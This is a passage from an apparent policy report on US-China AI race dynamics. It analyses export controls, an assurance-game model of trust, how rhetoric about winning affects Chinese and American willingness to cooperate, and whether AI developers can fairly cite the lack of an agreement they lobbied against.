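How long export controls remain useful in bargaining with China depends on how quickly Chinese chipmakers expand production. Rhodium Group compared strict enforcement with a more transactional policy that lets Chinese companies rent American compute. If Chinese chip production grows slowly, the United States would have 17 times China's compute in 2030 under strict enforcement and five times under the transactional policy. If it grows quickly, the figures are five times and three times. Relaxing the controls would then raise China's compute, relative to America's, by a factor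 of about 1.7 instead of 3.4. If the American government waits for a better moment to offer this, China may no longer need it much.

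## Whether talk of winning makes agreement less likely

Almost all of these proposals depend on each government holding back in the expectation that the other will too. When American leaders and executives say their country must win, they may weaken that expectation. They may also change how much each government thinks it would lose if it held back and the other did not. Game theory offers a simple way to distinguish these two effects.

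### Trust and the fear of losing

An assurance game is a situation in which each side prefers joint restraint, but only if it trusts the other to hold back too. Suppose the United States and China each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back or race. One country might score the four possible outcomes like this (the numbers are invented):

- R = 10 if both hold back
- T = 8 if it races while the other holds back
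- P = 2 if both race
- S = 0 if it holds back alone

Let p be the chance, in this country's estimate, that the other will hold back. Holding back is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. If R is larger than T, holding back is at least as good as racing when

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

Here P − S is what the country loses by holding back if its rival races, and R − T is what it gains by holding back if its rival does too. With the scores above, the country needs to think there is at least a 50% chance that its rival will hold back.

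| Situation | R | T | P | S | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defeat looks worse | 10 | 8 | 2 | −6 | 0.8 |
| Even the winner is in danger | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both of these changes | 10 | 4 | 2 | −6 | 0.57 |
| Winning beats joint restraint | 10 | 12 | 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |

If officials come to see defeat as a catastrophe, S might fall to −6, and the trust they need would rise to 80%. A government that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 60% would hold back in the starting case but race in this one, although its rival has done nothing different. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning about this from *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed deterrence by sabotage. That paper warns that some people in the Cold War thought it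 "better dead than Red", and that officials who think the same way about AI might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of it.

Evidence that AI could escape even the winner's control has the opposite effect. If T falls from 8 to 4, a 25% chance that the rival will show restraint is enough.

When T is larger than R, trust doesn't help. A country that scores sole victory at 12 and joint restraint at 10 will race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. Someone who expects victory to bring the "eternal 1991" of Amodei's entente strategy might score the outcomes this way. An agreement would then need inspections and penalties. If the country expected to lose 5 points by racing in secret, its T would fall from 12 to 7, and it would again hold back with enough trust (40% in this case).

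In his September 2026 essay, Amodei warned that AI might escape control and that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. With the numbers in the table, a reader who accepts both warnings needs slightly more trust than before, 57% instead of 50%. With slightly different numbers, the reader would need less trust than before. Such an essay could therefore make an agreement more or less likely, depending on which warning people believe, and we can't tell which from the logic alone.

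Each government also has to guess what the other thinks. If Beijing hears Americans call defeat intolerable, it can infer that Washington will hold back only if it trusts China a great deal. Beijing then has less reason to expect restraint, even if Amodei wrote his essay mainly for Americans.

### How Beijing reads American intentions

In a security dilemma, one country's steps to protect itself make another country feel less safe. The second country responds by arming, which seems to confirm the first one's fears. Rendall and colleagues think the prospect of superintelligence could start an intense security dilemma. They point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead. This difficulty probably also makes each government pay closer attention to what the other says it wants.

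Amodei wants a coalition to protect democracies, but to Beijing it looks like an attempt to gain military superiority over China. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to his January essay, criticised him for never mentioning the security dilemma and for using the word "entente", which recalls the alliances that preceded the First World War. It argued that emphasising hostility towards China would create the danger he wants to avoid.

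Chinese reactions to the September essay fit this account. The foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and an editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", as ABC News reported. The newspaper then interviewed three Chinese experts for *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and quoted Amodei's hope that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Stan reported that the commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence of an American bid for "technological hegemony". But the Associated Press linked similar remarks by the ministry to the American accusations about distillation, so it is unclear whether the ministry was responding to Amodei.

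These statements are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. China gains diplomatically by presenting itself as the reasonable side, and its ministries would probably have criticised any American call for chip controls. People can also distrust Amodei and still want cooperation with the United States. Xiao Qian, one of the three experts, said he was protecting his company from Chinese open-source models, yet she has proposed exchanges between the two countries on safety testing and AI incidents.

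But their distrust may lead them to reject the useful half of his message, the warning about loss of control. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. A Chinese official who agrees with Liu will dismiss the warning as marketing but believe that the plan to widen the American lead is sincere. In the game above, T then stays at 8 for Beijing, and Beijing trusts American restraint less.

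There is one first-hand account of American language making it harder for people in China to argue for AI safety rules. The American researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Chinese participant said at one of the meetings there that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This was one person's remark, and it concerned a government plan, which matters more to Beijing than an executive's essay.

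### Whether China is racing at all

Americans may be setting p too low if they are wrong about China's aims, as the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks they are. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In 2018, he and Stephen Cave warned that talk of an AI race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, whether or not anyone was racing. He now calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because China may start to race if Americans insist that it already is.

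Transformer, whose writer has studied the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives several reasons to believe him. China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The latest five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project would probably require. Chinese investment is also much smaller than American investment. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

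This is fairly good evidence about the government's priorities, but it is less reassuring about China's companies, which don't need a national plan to catch up. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and their best models are only seven or eight months behind the American ones. Chinese leaders could also change their priorities quickly if they came to agree with Amodei about what AI can do, and a government that wanted to race in secret wouldn't publish a strategy saying so.

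Chinese interest in AI safety has also continued through years of American talk about winning, even if that talk makes life harder for Chinese safety advocates. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University. It also compares a speech attributed to Xi about keeping AI under human control with American political rhetoric, and Xi comes across as more worried about safety than any prominent American politician.

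### Public support for cooperation

Hostile language might also turn Americans against an agreement. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, raised this possibility in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter to the Singapore newspaper The Straits Times. He cited a study showing that people are less willing to cooperate with an adversary after hearing negative descriptions of it. He didn't name the study, but it was probably Ghosn and Bayram's *The cost of dehumanization* (2025).

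Ghosn and Bayram recruited 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov in late 2018. Participants read that military and intelligence chiefs thought the United States needed Iran's help to defeat the terrorist group Islamic State in Syria. They then read about a fictional senator who had opposed working with Iran but changed his mind after a briefing. Half of the participants read that he had earlier said Iran was run by an "apocalyptic cult" and that an agreement with it was like one with the devil. The other half read that he had said the United States "should not cooperate with Iran under any circumstances". The researchers also varied whether he was a Republican or a Democrat.

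Participants rated their support for cooperating with Iran from 1 to 4. When the senator was a Republican, average support was 2.85 without the insults and 2.45 with them. The researchers estimated that the share who strongly supported cooperation fell from 20% to 9%, and the share who strongly opposed it rose from 7% to 16%. When the senator was a Democrat, the estimated effect of the insults was only a little over a third as large.

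These are sizeable effects for a single sentence, but they are weak evidence about the effect of Amodei's essay. He called China authoritarian and its potential lead a "grave danger", which is much milder than comparing its leaders to the devil. The participants who did not read the insults still read that the senator had completely opposed cooperation, which is harsher than anything Amodei has said about talks with China. The experiment therefore measured the added effect of dehumanising language over ordinary hostility, and Amodei's language is closer to ordinary hostility. Even the participants who read the insults were about evenly split on working with Iran, and 64% of all participants supported it.

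An older experiment that Ghosn and Bayram describe may be more relevant. Researchers showed Americans a disarmament plan and attributed it to either President Reagan or the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. People liked the plan better, and thought it more favourable to the United States, when they thought it was Reagan's. If Americans see China as an enemy, they may distrust an AI agreement just because Beijing has accepted it.

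It is hard to say how much an essay like Amodei's adds to this distrust. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home*, a study of American television, found that both CNN and Fox News increasingly portrayed China as a threat between 2010 and 2020, well before Amodei wrote about the entente strategy.

Politicians face criticism for dealing with China. After Senator Bernie Sanders held his panel with Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said he was walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. In September 2026, Senator Cantwell and 16 colleagues still urged Trump to negotiate. The public's view would matter most if a president wanted a formal treaty, which needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

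### Washington's willingness to regulate

The United States can't promise China that American companies will slow down unless it is willing to limit them, so anything that makes regulation harder at home also makes an agreement harder to reach. The evidence that talk of winning makes regulation harder is stronger than the evidence about public opinion.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up rules to win. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said before a hearing that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended the president's decision to revoke President Biden's order on AI, saying the order had held back American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

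Companies have cited competition with China both to oppose regulation and to seek government funding. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition could leave the United States behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. According to Transformer, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

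Trump's reaction to Amodei's essay shows how the argument for a lead over China can be used against a call for restraint. The day after the essay appeared, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that winning would help with the risks. Superville and Tang reported that he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He therefore agreed with Amodei that the United States must stay ahead of China, but rejected the slowdown that Amodei wanted the lead to make possible. Amodei had made this position easier to take by conceding in 2025 that China could jump ahead if the United States slowed down. Politicians can accept that worry without accepting his solution, which is to use the lead as a buffer that allows a slowdown.

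Washington might not regulate AI even if people stopped talking about China. Companies oppose rules because rules cost money, and they would find other arguments against them. Trump also doubts that the dangers are real, which has nothing to do with China. And the race hasn't prevented every form of oversight, since American companies joined the White House's voluntary accord about two weeks after Trump's remarks. Anthropic has even used the threat from China to argue for federal testing. But an agreement with China would depend on mandatory limits on the pace of development, which are much harder to reconcile with winning a race than testing is.

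### Views inside Chinese companies

The people who build Chinese models would have to carry out an agreement, and some would be well placed to report or conceal a breach. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published a blog post that spread widely in China. Zhang (2026) translated parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu wrote that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI cheap and open to everyone. He especially did not want Anthropic to control it, which he said would be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies".

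Liu's comparison is offensive, but his reasoning closely resembles Amodei's. Both think the most advanced AI would be disastrous in the wrong hands, and each works for a company he hopes will prevent this. Liu also gives a similar excuse for not slowing down. He expects AI to match his skill at writing specialised code within a year, and regrets it, but says other companies would build the same models if he stopped.

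On websites where Chinese engineers gather, readers overwhelmingly supported him, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it. Zhang argues that Chinese engineers used to feel they had a lot in common with their American counterparts, but are now starting to conclude that only anti-Chinese ideology motivates the Americans. She thinks they are partly mistaken, because they underestimate how sincerely Americans like Amodei believe in liberal democracy. When she explained Amodei's views to a well-travelled Chinese man who works around AI, he could hardly believe the reasoning was so simple.

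A popular blog post and its comments are a poor sample of what Chinese engineers think, and the angriest people are usually the most likely to comment. It's also unclear how much Amodei's words caused the anger. Liu objects to a few companies controlling AI while everyone else makes do with weaker systems, and he might feel the same if Amodei had never mentioned China. Chinese readers did have access to Amodei's own words, because some accounts on the Chinese app WeChat published full translations of his early 2025 interview, including his views on export controls, according to ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto*.

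If these attitudes last, they would probably do the most damage to the unofficial talks described earlier, which depend on company staff wanting to attend. They may matter less to a formal agreement, because Chinese companies will do what Beijing tells them. But inspectors would find it easier to work with engineers who believe the agreement protects them too.

### The case that it does little harm

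Supporters of the dominance argument can argue that Beijing responds more to American strength than to politeness. The game partly supports this. Suppose a longer American lead makes racing less rewarding for China, so that its payoff from racing falls from 8 to 7 if the US holds back (T) and from 2 to 1 if the US races too (P). Beijing then needs only a 25% chance of American restraint, instead of 50%, to prefer holding back. If talk of winning helps build the lead, it could make China more willing to agree even as it lowers China's trust.

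The same lead makes racing more attractive to the United States. If its T rises from 8 to 9 and its P from 2 to 5, the United States needs to be about 83% sure that China will hold back for holding back to be its own better choice. Good verification might provide that much confidence. Without it, a longer lead would bring China into negotiations but give the United States a reason to abandon them.

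Rendall and colleagues raise other doubts about the plan to lead first and negotiate later. They discuss the version by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to work on safety and then set up an international safety regime. He had to assume that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that Washington would still want a safety regime once it was far ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing global AI dominance and has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be safe.

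Officials seem to listen to whichever companies agree with them, which weakens another argument, that governments ignore what companies say. In 2025 the Trump administration resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China over the objections of national security experts, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes. Anthropic had asked for those sales to stop, but Nvidia wanted them to continue, so the administration was hardly ignoring the industry. Transformer reports that people who feared China would build AGI first had much more influence under Biden, and Chhabra helped to create the chip controls before he joined Anthropic.

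Officials don't always act on their rhetoric. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. A few months later, eight days after Amodei's essay appeared, he led the American side in talks with China about AI. Within the same month, the two governments agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. The essay didn't prevent the talks or the agreement, although Xi's visit to Washington was already planned when it appeared.

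The talks are weaker evidence than they seem, because a hotline requires almost no trust. If one government sets it up and the other never uses it, the first loses very little, so P − S in the game is close to zero. A country that slows down while its rival races could lose a great deal, so rhetoric that doesn't prevent a hotline could still prevent a slowdown.

Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later signed a missile agreement with it, which is probably the best historical evidence that harsh words are harmless. Leaders can evidently overcome their own language, though it may take a while. Ghosn and Bayram quote a study of Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, who kept his old view of Gorbachev until the Berlin Wall came down. Amodei thinks AI will become critically dangerous within a few years, which would leave leaders less time to change their minds.

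### Separating the words from the chip controls

Much of the Chinese anger at Amodei may really be about chips. The United States imposed sweeping export controls in October 2022, two years before he published the entente strategy, and Chinese officials were already demanding an end to such controls at the Geneva talks in May 2024. DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted at a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, has said that his company's problem was never money but bans on advanced chips. In a rebuttal to Amodei that appeared in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese AI engineer mostly disputed whether export controls could decide the race.

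The controls can also produce a security dilemma even if American officials avoid talk of winning. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which the United States uses harsher measures to slow Chinese AI and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

It would be easier to separate the effects of talk about winning from those of chip controls if governments changed one and kept the other fixed. The Trump administration came closest to this in 2025, when it talked of global dominance while loosening some chip controls. Beijing did not respond with more trust, and encouraged its companies to hold off buying the H200 chips that Trump had approved. The talk of dominance may have mattered, but China also wants to stop depending on American chips regardless of what Americans say.

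Rhetoric probably matters most when it reveals to Beijing what the export controls are for. If the United States restricted chips only to keep them out of weapons programmes, China could in principle get the restrictions lifted by letting inspectors check where the chips went. If the purpose is to widen the American lead, as Amodei wrote in September, China can satisfy it only by staying behind. The same export rule can therefore leave Beijing with very different expectations about whether the United States would ever hold back, depending on the purpose given for it.

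Falcucci thinks that Amodei's case for export controls may be sound, but that making it so prominent gives up political room to gain material leverage. He would rather stress what both countries stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did in their talks on limiting nuclear weapons. In the game, this means telling people that even the winner is in danger, which reduces the trust they need, and saying less about how terrible it would be to come second, because talking about that increases it.

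A change of tone alone might not achieve much in Beijing. Zhang writes that Chinese political analysts study balance sheets and opinion polls to explain what American leaders do, and tend to look for a coordinated plot against China. They would notice if the controls stayed the same. Amodei could communicate more by naming conditions, such as inspections of Chinese data centres, under which he would support relaxing some controls. If that raised the value of joint restraint for China from 10 to 12, and nothing else changed, restraint would be Beijing's better choice once the chance of American restraint passed 33%, instead of 50%.

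## Whether a developer can plead the lack of an agreement it argued against

AI developers often say that they can't safely slow down because their rivals won't. In terms of the escape condition, they claim to have no reasonable way out. Critics argue that some developers' own lobbying helps prevent an agreement with China, so those developers can't use its absence as an excuse.

Critics came close to making this charge in September 2026. Shultz (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that Amodei denies agitating for an AI cold war while doing so. Falcucci wrote in a letter to The Straits Times that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had described it as "authoritarian", a "grave danger" and "militarily existential".

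The charge applies only to a developer that says it would slow down if others did. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dissented from that idea two days before Amodei's essay appeared, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). If he sees no need to slow down, he doesn't need the lack of an agreement as an excuse.

### What would have to be true

For the charge to hold, four things must be true:

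1. An agreement was available, or governments could have made one available.
2. The developer's advocacy made an agreement less likely.
3. The developer could have foreseen this.
4. The developer could reasonably have taken a different position.

Nobody knows whether an agreement could have been reached. Trump didn't want new guardrails, and reliable ways to verify a moderate limit were probably still a few years off. But governments could have started work on verification and opened official talks much earlier. A developer whose lobbying delayed those efforts can't fairly use the delay to defend itself.

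It is also hard to show how much the advocacy mattered. There is fairly good evidence that talk of winning makes American regulation harder, but weaker evidence that it changes minds in Beijing.

It is easier to show that developers could foresee the consequences of their argument. Researchers warned in 2018 that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners, and Tegmark criticised the entente strategy soon after Amodei proposed it. Amodei evidently knew about the accusation by September 2026, since Shultz describes him denying it.

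A developer that wants America to stay ahead can still argue for an agreement. OpenAI did so in May 2026, when it proposed a US-led global body with China as a member.

### The driver and the firebreak

Criminal law has a similar problem with people who cause the emergency that they later cite as a defence. *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (1985), an influential article by the American law professor Paul Robinson, discusses this problem. In its main example, a camper van's defective muffler starts a forest fire that threatens a town. To stop the fire, the driver burns someone else's field as a firebreak. This would normally be arson, but the law often lets people do a smaller harm to prevent a much greater one, a defence known as necessity or choice of evils. The defence is harder to apply here because the driver started the fire.

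When Robinson wrote, Colorado's statute withheld the defence from anyone whose conduct had helped to cause the emergency, even if they had done nothing wrong. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a model statute that influenced the criminal law of many states, is more lenient. Under the code, a driver who recklessly caused the emergency loses the defence only for offences for which recklessness is enough. If he knew that his muffler threw sparks and drove into a dry forest anyway, a court could convict him of recklessly burning the field, but not of an offence that requires intent to burn it.

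The code is stricter about duress, the defence for people who commit a crime because someone threatens them with force. A person who recklessly got into a situation where such threats were probable loses the defence completely. Hawaii Revised Statutes' *§702-231 Duress* has almost the same wording.

Recklessness here means consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" when doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.

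Robinson thinks taking away the driver's defence punishes the wrong act. Once the fire is approaching the town, everyone should want him to burn the field, and he has less reason to do it if he expects to go to prison. A passer-by who helped him would also be innocent, although he did the same thing. Robinson would therefore always let the driver burn the field, and judge him on the earlier decision to drive. If he knew then that he might start a fire and make a firebreak necessary, he is guilty of recklessly causing the field's destruction. If he started the fire to have an excuse to burn his enemy's field, he is guilty of destroying it intentionally.

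Christopher (2017) writes in *Exculpation as Inculpation* that most criminal law theorists favour an approach like Robinson's, but that the law more often bars the defence because the person has "unclean hands".

On Robinson's approach, a developer might be right to keep building AI today, given that no agreement exists, and still have been wrong to lobby in a way that made one less likely. People tend to confuse these two questions when they argue about AI companies. If stopping alone would hand the lead to a more careless competitor, the developer's past lobbying doesn't make stopping alone a better idea, but the developer is still responsible for that lobbying.

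A developer that made an agreement less likely may also have a duty to do more than others to bring one about. Alexander (2021), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, discusses a woman who blows up a dam and puts a town at risk of flooding. He thinks she arguably has a duty to save the town because she endangered it.

The driver made his bad decision before he burned the field, but a developer is still lobbying against an agreement while it races, as if the driver took the same van back through the forest after every fire. Robinson's reason for protecting the firebreak doesn't extend to this continued lobbying, because a developer can change what it asks for at any time.

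### Where the comparison strains

Lobbying affects policy only through the decisions of presidents, legislators and officials, who have reasons of their own. Under the Model Penal Code, conduct causes a result only if the result would not have happened without it and the connection between them is not too remote. It would be almost impossible to show this for one company's lobbying.

Suppose the chance of an agreement within three years is 10%, and one company's advocacy lowers it to 9%. If no agreement follows, the chance that the advocacy made the difference is only about one in 90, and no court would convict anyone on that basis. But a company that believes AI could cause a catastrophe should still care about one percentage point. Alexander thinks a person's blame depends on the risks they believed they were creating and their reasons for creating them, whatever happens afterwards. On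 his view, someone who only slightly changed the odds can still deserve some blame.

China's leaders also choose how to respond. Alexander discusses a gunman who wants a farmer to draw first. If the gunman only taunts the farmer, and the farmer tries to kill him, the gunman may still defend himself, because an insult doesn't entitle anyone to shoot. If the gunman instead pretends to reach for his gun, the farmer reasonably fears for his life, and the gunman is to blame for what follows.

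Calling China authoritarian is at most a taunt, and Beijing would be mainly to blame if it rejected a good agreement over that. Beijing has more reason to fear lobbying to widen the American lead, so the lobbying is better evidence for the charge than the adjectives Falcucci objected to.

Arguing for a policy is also lawful, and officials need to hear what companies honestly believe. Robinson thinks otherwise lawful conduct can be criminal if its aim is to create an excuse for a crime. His example is a man who falsely claims to have a violent person's stolen watch, hoping the owner will attack him and give him an excuse to kill. There is no evidence that any AI developer calls for a lead in order to prevent an agreement, so critics can plausibly allege only recklessness or carelessness.

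A developer's models probably put more pressure on its rivals than its essays do. Amodei wrote in November that leading the industry helps Anthropic spread good practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The idea of a self-created emergency may therefore apply better to building frontier AI than to talking about China. Anthropic joined a race in which it could expect to come under pressure, and the code's duress rule denies an excuse to anyone who recklessly puts themselves in that position.

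Anthropic can reply that it joined the race to make it safer. Robinson criticises the duress rule with the example of someone who enters a dangerous situation to help a relative held hostage. That person may know threats are likely without deserving blame for everything the threats lead to. Taking a risk is also reckless only if the risk was unjustifiable, so Anthropic's reply depends on whether it has made AI safer overall, which people strongly dispute.

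### Three developers

Three hypothetical developers build equally good models, and all point out that no agreement exists. One lobbies for an American lead and against talks with China, another lobbies for an American lead and for talks, and the third says nothing about either.

A developer that lobbies against talks has the weakest case. It can't complain that there is no agreement, because it asked for that outcome. It could argue that Beijing would have broken any agreement, so its lobbying didn't prevent one that would have worked. But then it needs good evidence for that claim, and it should stop saying that it would slow down if China did too.

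None of the leading American developers has clearly taken this position in its main public statements. Anthropic came closest in December 2025, when Chhabra asked senators for as large a lead as possible, but he did not argue against talks.

Whether a developer that supports both a lead and talks can plead the lack of an agreement depends largely on how hard it pushes for each. If it holds 20 meetings with officials about chips and mentions talks once in an essay, officials will reasonably conclude that chips are its priority. Anthropic was roughly in this position before September 2026, but Amodei's three-step plan puts the company much closer to supporting both. OpenAI has supported talks at some times and left them out of its requests at others.

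Staying silent about an agreement is a weaker defense than it seems. A silent developer hasn't made an agreement less likely by arguing against one, but by building its models it still pushes its rivals to hurry. Under the Model Penal Code, failing to act is generally a crime only for someone with a duty to act, and helping to create a danger is one of the usual sources of such a duty. A developer that stayed silent can't claim that it looked for a way out of the race.

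No large American developer has been completely silent about an agreement, and some of their requests would affect one without mentioning it. In 2025 Google proposed a norm against in-depth evaluations by foreign governments. That norm would rule out mutual inspections, but Hassabis has supported international audits, so it is hard to say whether Google as a whole is for or against an agreement.

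### What a developer can say in reply

A developer might sincerely believe that an authoritarian victory would be worse than the risks of racing. It would then be claiming that it chose the lesser evil, rather than that it had no choice. Anthropic mostly argues this. Amodei wrote in November that if the company ever stopped believing that it is possible to build AI safely, "we would stop". He also said that it had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A company that can stop is not under duress, so it keeps going because it thinks this is better than stopping, and others can question that judgment.

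Under the code, someone who honestly believes that a harm is necessary can still lose part of the defence if they were reckless or negligent in judging the need for it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't just stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei has mostly asserted, rather than shown, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to decide everything else.

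Even if Amodei is right about the danger, an agreement that really held China back would deal with it. Fear of a Chinese victory is therefore a good argument against a unilateral pause, but not against the developer working harder for a verified agreement.

The developer can also argue that lobbying for chip controls makes an agreement more likely, not less, because Beijing will only sign one when it is losing. Salib's case for threatening to restrict trade rests on similar reasoning. This may well be true, and if it is, it defeats the critics' charge completely.

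But this argument only works if the developer is willing to see the lead traded away, or at least frozen. In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". A developer that never says how large a lead is enough can also make the argument indefinitely, since each year without an agreement seems to show that the lead is still too small.

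Anthropic's best reply is that Amodei publicly supports verified limits. Since his December 2026 post about a global pause, it has been wrong to say that he argues against all agreements. He doubts that such a pause will happen, but it would be unfair to blame him for an honest forecast.

His December statement can't excuse what Anthropic asked for in 2025, though. The company also risked little by it, because it is safe to promise to accept a deal you never expect to see. People who doubt him will want to know what Anthropic is doing to make the deal possible.

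### What good faith would require

A developer acting in good faith would say what agreement it would accept. It could promise, for example, that within 30 days it would stop training models above a stated amount of compute, provided that the main Chinese developers did the same and inspectors could enter large data centres in both countries. It would also say whether Chinese developers could catch up during the pause, which Amodei has left open. Terms this specific would let either government test whether the developer meant them.

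It would also pay for verification. IFP put the number of people who work on verification at barely 50, so doubling it would cost about $50 million a year at $1 million each. Anthropic could afford that, since it had just had two profitable quarters in a row when Karpf wrote about it in September. Developers could also offer their own data centres for the mock agreements that IFP recommends.

Researchers from several companies already attend unofficial talks, mostly as individuals. A developer would show more commitment by sending someone who could speak for the company. Executives have access to political leaders. Shultz noted, for example, that Altman was reportedly going to a state dinner during Xi's September visit. Developers could also ask for talks every time they ask Congress for chip controls, which would take almost no extra effort.

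Developers would find it hardest to say which export controls they would relax, and when. They could most easily start with rented computing power, because American companies can withdraw it. A developer might support renting chips in inspected data centres to Chinese companies after six months of successful inspections, but oppose sales of chipmaking equipment for much longer. Amodei has not said what would change his mind about the controls. He could reasonably insist on keeping them all, but he would then need to say what else the United States should offer.

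Publishing all this could weaken American negotiators, because Beijing would know in advance what a leading company was prepared to accept, so a developer could fairly give the government some of the details in private. But outsiders couldn't check private promises, so a developer that kept its terms secret would have to rely more on visible actions, such as funding verification and sending senior staff to the talks.
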